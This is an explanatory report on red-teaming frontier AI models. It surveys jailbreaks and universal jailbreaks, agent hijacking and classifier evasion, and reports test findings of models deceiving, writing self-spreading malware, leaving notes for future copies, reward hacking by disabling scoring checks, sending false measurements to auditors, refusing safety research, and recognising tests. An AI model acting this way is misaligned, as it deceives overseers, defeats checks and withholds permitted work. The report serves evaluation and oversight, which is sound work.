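Testers can reach a model through the ordinary product, a programming interface or a platform that shows several answers side by side. The choice affects what they look for. A chat window encourages them to explore as users would, while a programming interface lets them run thousands of attempts. For open-ended work, OpenAI often gives testers broad instructions and lets them explore what interests them. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked.

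The early attacks are often simple. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic methods often worked as well as attacks that use a model's internal mathematics, and sometimes better. One model that could read images usually refused typed illegal requests but often complied when the request appeared inside a picture. The team also examines the software around the model, and in one video application it found an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal resources.

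Elicitation is slower and more technical. Modern models work through long tasks inside a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after an error. A poor harness can make a capable model look weak. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when its harness condensed earlier work to keep the important parts available.

Results also depend on how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) the model is allowed to use. In AISI's cyber tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI recommends calling a score that is still rising at the limit a lower bound. It now gives testers advice on elicitation and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. The advice should prevent some underestimates,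 but it makes testers partly reliant on the developer's account of how to get the best from its model.

### AI agents as testers

AI systems now do much of the repetitive work. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT generates attacks, varies them and scores the replies. These tools produce far more attempts than people can but have tended to repeat familiar tricks. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes one remedy. One model generates a list of things an attacker might want from the target, and OpenAI then trains a second model to get them. The second model receives a reward for succeeding and another for attacking in a way it has not tried before.

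Agents can also plan and run the attacks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) proposes a system in which an agent manages the workflow while a person chooses the goals. The paper cites a 2025 benchmark by Dawson and colleagues in which the best models of the time solved up to 61% of 70 red-teaming challenges, and did some of the hard ones thousands of times more efficiently than people. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts found a jailbreak and used Codex to build a harness that applied it automatically throughout long tasks.

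People still need to check the results, because an agent can earn a high score by cheating. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. AI graders also have limits, so Bullwinkel and colleagues use them to spot hate speech but rely on human specialists to judge answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons.

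Nobody can read every transcript of a large test. AISI has released a tool called Transect that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide which parts to examine closely and check their interpretation against the original record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows what can go wrong without enough checking. The company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, but the search missed some. Staff noticed this while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in among them.

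Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts with a simple filter and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. This found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but the first gap was discovered because an outsider was about to look, and having Claude review Claude again raises the problem of shared blind spots.

### Reproducing a result and rating its severity

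Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a prompt produces an alarming answer, testers may not know how often it will do so again, why it worked, or which similar prompts would work too. Such failures are usually harder to reproduce and explain than ordinary software flaws, so testers repeat the attack many times and may vary the wording and settings. In a check for gender bias, Microsoft's team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

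A low success rate can still matter. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $10, an attacker who can recognise a success will spend an average of $500 to get one. OpenAI suggests reporting this expected cost along with the success rate.

Testers then rate how serious the finding is. OpenAI has asked them for a rating such as low, medium or high, with their reasons. In summer 2026 Anthropic published a more detailed draft for cyber jailbreaks, which scores four things:

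- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could discover it.

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level should be several times as serious as the one below. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. Reviewers can raise the level when the formula seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

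Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then would have been serious. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This is a reasonable way to measure added danger, but it means a rating can fall when a rival releases an equally capable model, even if nobody has fixed anything. The rule against lowering a level also does not help if the developer's reviewers choose low scores from the start.

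Outside testers complain that developers grade their reports themselves. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that developers often use criteria testers can't see and have a reason to play the reports down. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published criteria and an appeal to an independent expert. A shared scale may be on its way. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed one, modelled on the system security experts use for software flaws.

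### From report to repair

A useful report lets someone else understand and repeat the test. Ahmad and colleagues ask for the prompts, the model's replies, the type of risk, the rating and any context behind it. OpenAI's playbook adds the exact system tested, the budget, the harness, the checks for cheating, refusals and faulty tasks, and the claim the test supports. Stating the claim matters because a fair comparison between two models may provide little evidence of the most that either can do.

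The developer decides how to respond to what testers find. OpenAI's staff work out whether each example breaks an existing policy. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. At Microsoft the red team only finds faults, and product teams design the fixes. Keeping the jobs separate means that testers don't have to grade their own fixes, but they also can't insist that a fault be fixed.

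A repair can fail or create a new fault, so testers should attack the model again after each one. Microsoft developed its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues aim to make a successful attack cost more than it is worth. They don't expect the process to produce a model that nobody can break.

The findings can also become permanent tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts from its human testers, used GPT-4 to write many more like them, and checked automatically that the system refused or safely reworded the requests. Developers can run such tests on every new version with little effort. But the tests cover only dangers that someone has already found, so people or agents still need to look for others in each new model.

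### Ten days with an unreleased model

An invented example shows how time spent on one of these steps leaves less for the others. Four testers have ten working days, or 40 tester-days in total, to find out whether a new model could help a moderately skilled criminal break into company networks. They have access to a nearly finished version with its safeguards, a helpful-only version and the raw chains of thought.

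| Work | Planned tester-days | Actual tester-days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Setting up and running a baseline | 4 | 6 |
| Open-ended probing | 8 | 8 |
| Elicitation on the helpful-only version | 10 | 9 |
| Building a new test for this threat | 4 | 0 |
| Reproducing findings and reading transcripts | 5 | 7 |
| Rating severity | 1 | 1 |
| Retesting after a repair | 4 | 2 |
| Writing the report and answering the developer's comments | 4 | 7 |
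| **Total** | **40** | **40** |

The connection keeps failing on day 1, and the baseline is not ready until midday on day 2. All four then probe the protected version. On the morning of day 4, one of them finds a jailbreak.

Two testers try to reproduce the jailbreak, succeed in 12 of 200 attempts (6%), and tell the developer on day 5. The other two work on elicitation. The model solves 6 of 20 existing cyber tasks with the basic harness, and 11 by day 7 with a better harness and a larger budget. Colleagues read the transcripts and reject two successes in which the model had found the answer file, leaving a checked score of 9. On day 8, an even larger budget produces 12 successes, but there is only time for an AI reviewer to check them. The pair who reproduced the jailbreak rate the jailbreak that morning and start writing in the afternoon.

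The developer delivers a new filter that evening. On day 9 two testers repeat the original jailbreak 50 times without success. If the filter had done nothing, the chance of 50 failures in a row would be about 5%. If it had halved the success rate to 3%, the chance would be about 22%, so the repair may be only partial. The testers have no time to try variations of the attack. Everyone spends day 10 on the developer's comments and the final text.

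The team gave up the new test first. The existing tasks are public, so the model may have seen some of the answers in training. The team also never used the chains of thought to check whether the model was underperforming on purpose. Charnock and colleagues expect such losses when testers have three weeks or less, because testers then fall back on existing tools and usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. A good report would state these limits and call 9 out of 20 a lower bound.

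Doubling the engagement to 20 days could more than double the time for testing. Setting up and reporting took 13 of the 40 tester-days, which left 27 for testing. If those two jobs took no longer in a 20-day engagement, the team would have 67 tester-days for testing, about two and a half times as many. But the developer would also have more time to change the model.

### Who wrote these accounts

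Nearly everything public about these methods comes from developers, their industry body or testers who work with them, and it mostly describes how they intend to work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes approaches its members have "used or considered", which leaves open how often they use them. OpenAI's paper gives several examples of findings that led to a repair or a new test, but no count of the findings that led to neither. Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024, and its paper presents five in detail. Only one of the five accounts mentions a completed repair.

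Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more critical of developers. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models before release, reports that developers listen but dispute how serious findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. These are the experiences of two people who want developers to treat testers better, and the xAI report wasn't part of a formal engagement. Still, developers would be unlikely to include such experiences in accounts of their own methods.

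## Case reports of testing for misuse

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether someone could use it to do serious harm, such as making a weapon or breaking into a company's network. The cases published since 2022 include tests of models with and without safeguards, and developers wrote most of the accounts.

### Two early engagements

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives their number as more than 50, whereas the Frontier Model Forum counted 41. They worked in several rounds, first on early versions and then on versions with safeguards that OpenAI was still developing. The experts found the rawest version, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, too difficult to use well. If they had tested only that version, they would probably have underestimated what GPT-4 could do.

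The weapons experts found that GPT-4 could criticise a plan for acquiring materials, suggest equipment and suppliers, and rework some harmful compounds already described online, but they could not get it to design new ones. Its answers were often vague, impractical or wrong, and longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes. The cybersecurity experts found that it could explain flaws in short programs and draft realistic phishing emails if given facts about the target, but it was poor at turning a flaw into a working attack.

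One tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature and checking what was for sale. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the combined system found alternative chemicals that anyone could look up and try to buy. The tester's order arrived at their home even though the supplier had insisted on a university address, and OpenAI could not tell why. Testing the model alone would have missed both the ability added by the tools and the supplier's doubtful check.

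OpenAI trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect harmful content, to its monitoring. OpenAI judged the released version significantly safer than the early one but acknowledged that many risks remained. The outside experts had tested only earlier versions. OpenAI's own staff red-teamed the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before its public release. OpenAI acknowledged that it had mostly chosen outside experts with advanced education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably affected the risks they looked for.

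In 2023, Anthropic ran a six-month red-teaming project with biosecurity experts, who used a private interface without the monitoring on the public product. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than they could with the internet alone. Anthropic thought the effect was probably small but growing fast, and that it could become a real danger within two to three years.

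Anthropic found that fairly simple changes in training reduced harmful answers, and that filters made it harder to collect the many correct pieces of information an attacker would need. It put these measures into its public model, but published no before-and-after figures and did not report whether the experts attacked the model again after the changes. It kept the details private because they were sensitive, so outsiders could not verify the danger or how well the measures worked.

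### Government testers and the safeguards of 2025

AISI began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the testers far more access than a real attacker would have, including prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off its system for banning accounts and disabled some protections so that the testers could attack others separately.

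AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led OpenAI to change the product, change how it enforced its rules, or retrain its classifiers. One group of faults lay between components, where OpenAI's configuration of the product meant that harmful material could get in or out without triggering moderation. Better classifiers would not have fixed these faults, because the material was never checked.

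The two teams met about once a week, and AISI attacked the safeguards again after OpenAI had strengthened them. After several rounds of testing, the repairs had made attacks harder, but AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, which work on most or all harmful requests of a given kind. Finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got an attacker banned outside the test.

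CAISI tested a different weakness in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. The team had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws but at first thought other protections made them impossible to exploit. After further analysis, it combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and this attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer session remotely and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day but did not mention a retest.

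Both institutes also tested the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received early versions of the classifiers, models with different amounts of protection, design documents and lists of known weaknesses. They also saw the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a failed attack had come close to succeeding.

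The testers found that hidden instructions could mislead the classifiers and that several kinds of disguised request got past them. Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of disguised requests. One universal jailbreak exposed a deeper problem, so Anthropic restructured the safeguards instead of blocking that single attack. The testers later built an automated system that developed a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using that result to improve its defences when it published its account. Anthropic kept giving the institutes new versions to attack, but it did not report how many hours they spent testing or how well the repaired versions resisted attack.

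OpenAI and Anthropic published these accounts on the same day in September 2025. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) confirmed that it had received in-depth access and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. NIST, of which CAISI is part, did the same. The companies are unlikely to have misreported the main facts, because both institutes endorsed their posts. But they were free to choose which faults to describe, and they had fixed most of those they described.

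### Biology and chemistry tests of Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, which went to the public, has many more safeguards than Claude Mythos 5, which went to a small group of vetted organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports tests in which experts sought help with weapons from an early helpful-only version.

In one trial, seven chemists with PhDs worked with the model and three worked with only the internet. Outside experts graded their plans. The model gave significant uplift, meaning that the chemists who used it did better than those who didn't. But the comparison group had only three people, so one unusually weak or strong chemist could have changed the result.

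Five three-person teams also planned a catastrophic biological attack as a paper exercise. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers in the wider programme complained that the model tended to produce overcomplicated designs, made optimistic plans that it later withdrew, and presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones.

Anthropic got its strongest warning about new kinds of weapon from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists did better than all three teams with plant disease specialists. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

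This evidence is weaker than it may sound. If all six teams had been equally good, there would still have been a one-in-five chance of generalists taking the top two places. No team worked without the model, so the time saved is only an estimate.

Some results probably understated the model's abilities. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long virology task, just below the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, although the older Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.82. Anthropic attributes the lower score to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earned marks, and doesn't think the model had become less capable. In the chemistry tests, people with more expertise and more skill at drawing out the model's abilities got more help from it, so a low score from a hurried or inexpert tester is poor evidence of safety.

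Anthropic decided to treat the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It judged that the model could not yet replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons, but said this was much less clear than it had been for earlier models. It therefore equipped Fable 5 with classifiers that pass advanced biology requests to an older model.

Those classifiers also caught many harmless questions. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes that reduced biology-related hand-overs to the older model by about 85% in the company's tests. A red team's results for the June classifiers do not measure how well the August ones prevent misuse, so safeguards need retesting after a developer loosens them as well as after it repairs them.

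### Attacks on Fable 5's cyber safeguards

AISI first tested the underlying model's hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In tests of early checkpoints, the model completed an attack on one small company network in 6 of 10 attempts. On a similar network with basic defences, it got as far as step 21 of 23. Unlike real companies, the ranges had no staff responding to intrusions, but AISI also thought that a larger token budget would probably improve the results. Such findings go out of date quickly. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built.

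Anthropic planned to release this model to the public with safeguards that it expected to hold for several days against leading experts. Besides running a bounty, it had several groups attack the safeguards before release. The outside firms mostly attacked Claude Opus 4.8, an older model with very similar safeguards.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful requests within hours; later, sometimes several steps of an attack, but no reliable way to complete a long one |
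| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one method, and about five more looking for a universal jailbreak | Exploited one browser flaw and completed some simpler tasks; found no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |
| ALICE | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful single requests answered |
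| Anthropic's own AI agent | Up to 400 turns per attempt | Completed 5% of short tasks |

AISI and the unnamed partner attacked the same launch safeguards. The partner used known jailbreaks and got no harmful answers, while AISI's experts developed their own and got harmful answers to single requests within hours. The safeguards held up better against long attacks, which matter more because an attacker usually has to complete a series of steps. AISI warned that it was still adapting its methods to multi-step tasks, so the time it took was not a fair measure of how strong the safeguards were.

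Anthropic released Fable 5 while AISI was still testing it. The company said it would keep improving the safeguards with AISI's help, but the system card did not name a specific fix for AISI's jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either form of it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both forms for all users.

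Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that other public models could find the same flaws. It added that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Ma (2026) reported a cybersecurity chief executive's view that the research had been for defence, in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*.

Anthropic repaired the fault anyway by training a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so other methods might still work. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online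 after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

Anthropic considered the Amazon finding minor, yet it led to a new classifier and a government retest within three weeks. AISI's jailbreak, which had also produced answers about finding and exploiting flaws, did not delay the release. The difference may have depended more on who was demanding a fix than on how serious the problem was.

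In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, though this does not rule out less serious ones. The company also found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

### Could an attacker get the same help elsewhere?

A common objection to this kind of testing, which Anthropic raised about the Amazon report, is that testers may report dangerous answers from a model without checking whether the same information could be found with a search engine. In 2023 OpenAI noted that the information in one of its own examples of GPT-4's weapons-related answers was available online and not specific enough to use.

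The objection is strong in the Amazon case because every other model Anthropic tried, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, blocking it protects hardly anyone and hinders people defending their systems.

Misuse tests should measure uplift against what people could do without the model. In 2023 Anthropic called for repeated experiments comparing models with a search engine, and its 2026 chemistry trial was a small step toward this. For GPT-5, OpenAI relied partly on experts' estimates, which are quicker to collect than experimental results. But an expert may misjudge what a novice would find difficult, or forget that a novice wouldn't notice the model's mistakes.

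A model can help an attacker even if every fact it gives is public, because the attacker may not know which facts matter or how to combine them. Measuring uplift also accounts for this weakness in the objection. GPT-4's testers thought attackers might benefit from its feedback on their own plans, which a search engine could not provide. By 2026 several reviewers said Mythos 5 gave help that "few people could provide on demand" but stayed within published knowledge.

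The choice of baseline can change how much risk a model appears to add. Suppose people using only the internet complete a dangerous task 5% of the time, and each of four successive models raises that rate by three percentage points. The fourth model adds only three points over the third, but it adds twelve over the internet alone, bringing the success rate to 17%.

Anthropic's cyber rules use the abilities of other widely available models as a baseline. Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that those models could not easily find, so it may allow more as they improve. This is reasonable for a company deciding how much danger its own product adds, since an attacker it turns away could use another model. A government judging the danger from all AI models together also needs to compare it with the danger if there were no AI at all.

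One developer's weak safeguards can make a jailbreak of another developer's model look less serious. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. If either of those two models could give an attacker the same help as Fable 5, jailbreaking Fable 5 would add little. But a less capable model is a poor substitute even with no safeguards, so testers have to compare the models' capabilities as well as the cost of breaking their safeguards.

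### Engagements that left no report

These cases are public because someone agreed to publish them. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, a red team that found a problem serious enough to make the company shelve a model would need OpenAI's permission to report it.

Other engagements may fail because the testers lose access, run out of time or cannot agree on terms with the developer. Developers have little reason to describe these failures in a system card, nor do testers have much reason to complain if they want another invitation. Some tests never start, and when a developer declines to take part, there are no findings to publish. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the US government's new framework for testing models before release relies on developers agreeing to take part.

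The AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that it had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people during a cyber test. By 1 October 2026, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and could resume most evaluations (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). If a system card from that period had no AISI cyber result, a reader could not have told from the card alone whether AISI had paused its work, the developer had not invited AISI to test the model, or the developer had left the result out.

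Selective publication could mislead readers in either direction. Repairs will seem more common than they are if developers publish mainly the faults they fixed, and safeguards will seem weaker than they are if independent testers publish mainly their successful attacks. To correct for this, developers and testers would have to list every engagement when it begins, including those that later produce no results.

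## Case reports of testing how a model itself behaves

Besides testing how people could misuse a model, testers also check whether the model itself behaves dangerously, for example by deceiving, cheating or acting without authorisation. They usually invent a situation in which bad conduct would help the model succeed, run the model through it many times, and review what it did.

### Apollo's advice about Claude Opus 4

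Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early checkpoint for deception and sabotage. Anthropic published Apollo's summary in the system card. It ended: "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally."

The checkpoint deceived more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading malware, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed and did not think the checkpoint could cause a catastrophe. Apollo based its advice on how often the model deceived, because the damage the model could do was still limited.

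Anthropic replied that it had seen much the same behaviour. It attributed most, but not all, of it to the checkpoint being far too willing to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Most of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none resembled the instructions an ordinary assistant would get. Anthropic still called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

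Anthropic worked on the fault and released a later version, but it had no results from Apollo's tests on that version. It concluded from similar scenarios of its own that the final model behaved roughly like other released models. A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic had not brought Apollo back to test the final model, but thought companies that neither admit the risks nor reduce them were far worse. The criticism about Apollo is fair, because rerunning the same scenarios would have shown directly whether the fix had worked. Without those results, the public has only the developer's account of the fix, even though an outside group reported the fault.

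Anthropic published the harshest sentence Apollo wrote and still gave Apollo early versions of at least two later models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The case is also relevant to the fear that testers will lose access if they report harsh findings.

### METR on o3 and GPT-5

METR tested OpenAI's o3 for three weeks before the model's release in April 2025. The tests were meant to measure ability, but METR repeatedly found runs in which o3 had cheated. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* gives the rate as roughly 1–2% of attempts.

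That June, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described the cheating in detail. When asked to write a fast program, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and disabled the step that would have timed the work properly. Such cheating occurred in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, and o3 cheated in every run of one of them. METR suspects that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring program, but those tasks were also harder.

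Misunderstanding may explain some of o3's cheating, since on some tasks it seemed to treat the shortcut as acceptable. But on the fast-program task, o3 answered no all ten times METR asked whether the plan matched what the user wanted. On another task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR presented that task as helping scientists whose work had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, though METR concedes that the model could probably tell the story was made up.

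To count the cheats, METR looked for suspiciously high scores and had another AI model read the records. It compared the two methods on runs of an older Claude model. Both methods caught two of the cheats, the high scores alone revealed one more, and the AI reader alone found another two, for five in total. If the methods missed cheats independently, the usual estimate of the true total is 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6, which would mean both missed one. The numbers are tiny, and both methods could easily miss a subtle cheat, so METR was right to warn that its rates might be much too low.

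METR wrote a classifier to find suspicious reasoning in o3's chains of thought. OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries and gave METR the 15 most suspicious chains and 10 random ones. The flagged chains did contain reasoning about cheating. This arrangement let METR check some of o3's reasoning while protecting OpenAI's secrets. It did not stop the cheating, and all of METR's published examples come from the version OpenAI released. METR also advised against training the model with a penalty whenever a monitor catches it cheating, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

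When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it was able to use AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review exposed many cases of cheating and helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions that might reveal whether the results were misleading, which increased METR's confidence. Sato, who worked on the evaluation, said that METR had redacted details of the checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning, and some context about an interim report that OpenAI received on 1 August, but that none of this affected the conclusions.

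The redactions matter somewhat because readers could not see the exact questions and answers behind part of METR's confidence. METR also relied on its GPT-5 conclusion in November, when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk step from GPT-5 on the basis that nothing critical to risk had changed in its design or training incentives. Outsiders can hardly know whether such changes were made unless the developer tells them.

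Apollo Research also tested GPT-5 before release. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that the model deceived less often than o3 but still sent false measurements to auditors and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. How much it deceived depended heavily on how strongly the prompt stated its goal.

### Two rivals test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* reports that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The companies wanted to learn what kinds of bad behavior the models were prone to and did not try to fully analyze how that behavior could lead to harm.

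Anthropic and OpenAI published their results together in August. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. METR had caught o3 cheating on software tasks, yet it did best in these simulated scenarios about misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation, which suggests that a model's results depend a great deal on which behaviours the testers choose.

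Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that scheming rates averaged below 25% in the scenarios that tempted models to scheme, meaning to pursue a goal covertly against their instructions. Reasoning models had both the highest and lowest rates.

A competitor has the skill to test a frontier model and little commercial reason to make it look good. But each company knew the other was writing about its models at the same time, and both gain if the public thinks voluntary testing is enough. The findings could help with later models but could not delay a release, because all the models tested were already public. By the time the results appeared, GPT-5 had replaced OpenAI's tested models in ChatGPT.

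### When a model recognises the test

All these tests assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption, and the problem became hard to ignore with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* includes Apollo's findings on an early version of the model. That version used strategic deception in 0% of cases, against up to 12% for the comparison models, but it referred unambiguously to being tested in 58% of cases, against 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. In at least some scenarios, it was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, so Apollo could not rule out that this suspicion partly explained the low deception rate.

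The same test result can support very different conclusions, depending on how often the model recognised the test. Suppose a tester runs a model 100 times and sees no deception. If every run counts, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of deception is below about 3%. If the model recognised the test in 58 runs and behaved well for that reason, only the other 42 show how it ordinarily behaves, and the limit rises to about 7%. If it also recognised the test in 30 more runs without mentioning it, 12 runs are left and the limit is about 22%.

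Evaluation awareness can also make bad results unreliable. Anthropic raised the possibility that earlier models had recognised that the scenarios were fictional and "played along", in which case some of the alarming behaviour was closer to acting.

Anthropic accepted that its scenarios urgently needed to be more realistic but argued that its evidence of safety still held. Sonnet 4.5 mostly remarked on tests that a human reader would also have found odd, and it did not remark on many subtler ones. The model had also behaved much the same in training, tests and trial use. An older Claude model checked about 10% of Sonnet 4.5's coding work for Anthropic's staff and found no increase in worrying actions.

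The evidence from trial use is the stronger of these arguments, because staff doing their jobs are not staging a test. However, a model rarely has much to gain by deceiving anyone during ordinary coding, and the staged tests were meant for situations where it does. The argument from subtler tests is weaker, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A few weeks later, Anthropic gave this as a reason for not publishing full results from its blackmail and murder scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that the model often remarked on being tested, and that Anthropic assumed it also knew when it did not say so.

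### No verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, on 24 and 26 January 2026. It saw no egregious misconduct in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it would learn little without spending a long time building new experiments. Apollo therefore gave no formal assessment. In a summary they wrote together, Apollo and Anthropic ask readers not to treat the work as evidence for or against the model.

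Apollo could have truthfully reported that it had found nothing egregious, but many readers would have taken that as a pass. To avoid misleading them, it declined to make a judgment, giving up a finding and some publicity. Anthropic still released the model, without the outside check it had sought.

AISI spent three working days on an early checkpoint of the same model. It gave the model the part of a research assistant inside an AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. It found none, and it compared the model with two predecessors:

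| AISI's measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mentions being tested, without prompting | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out which of two conversations is a test | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Refuses to help with safety research | 62% | 60% | 26% |

Opus 4.6 was better at telling tests from real use but less inclined to mention it, so anyone who tracked only the first row would have wrongly concluded that the problem was going away. Apollo had found that the same model often talked about tests, so whether a model mentions them also depends on the scenario. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than its earlier models had.

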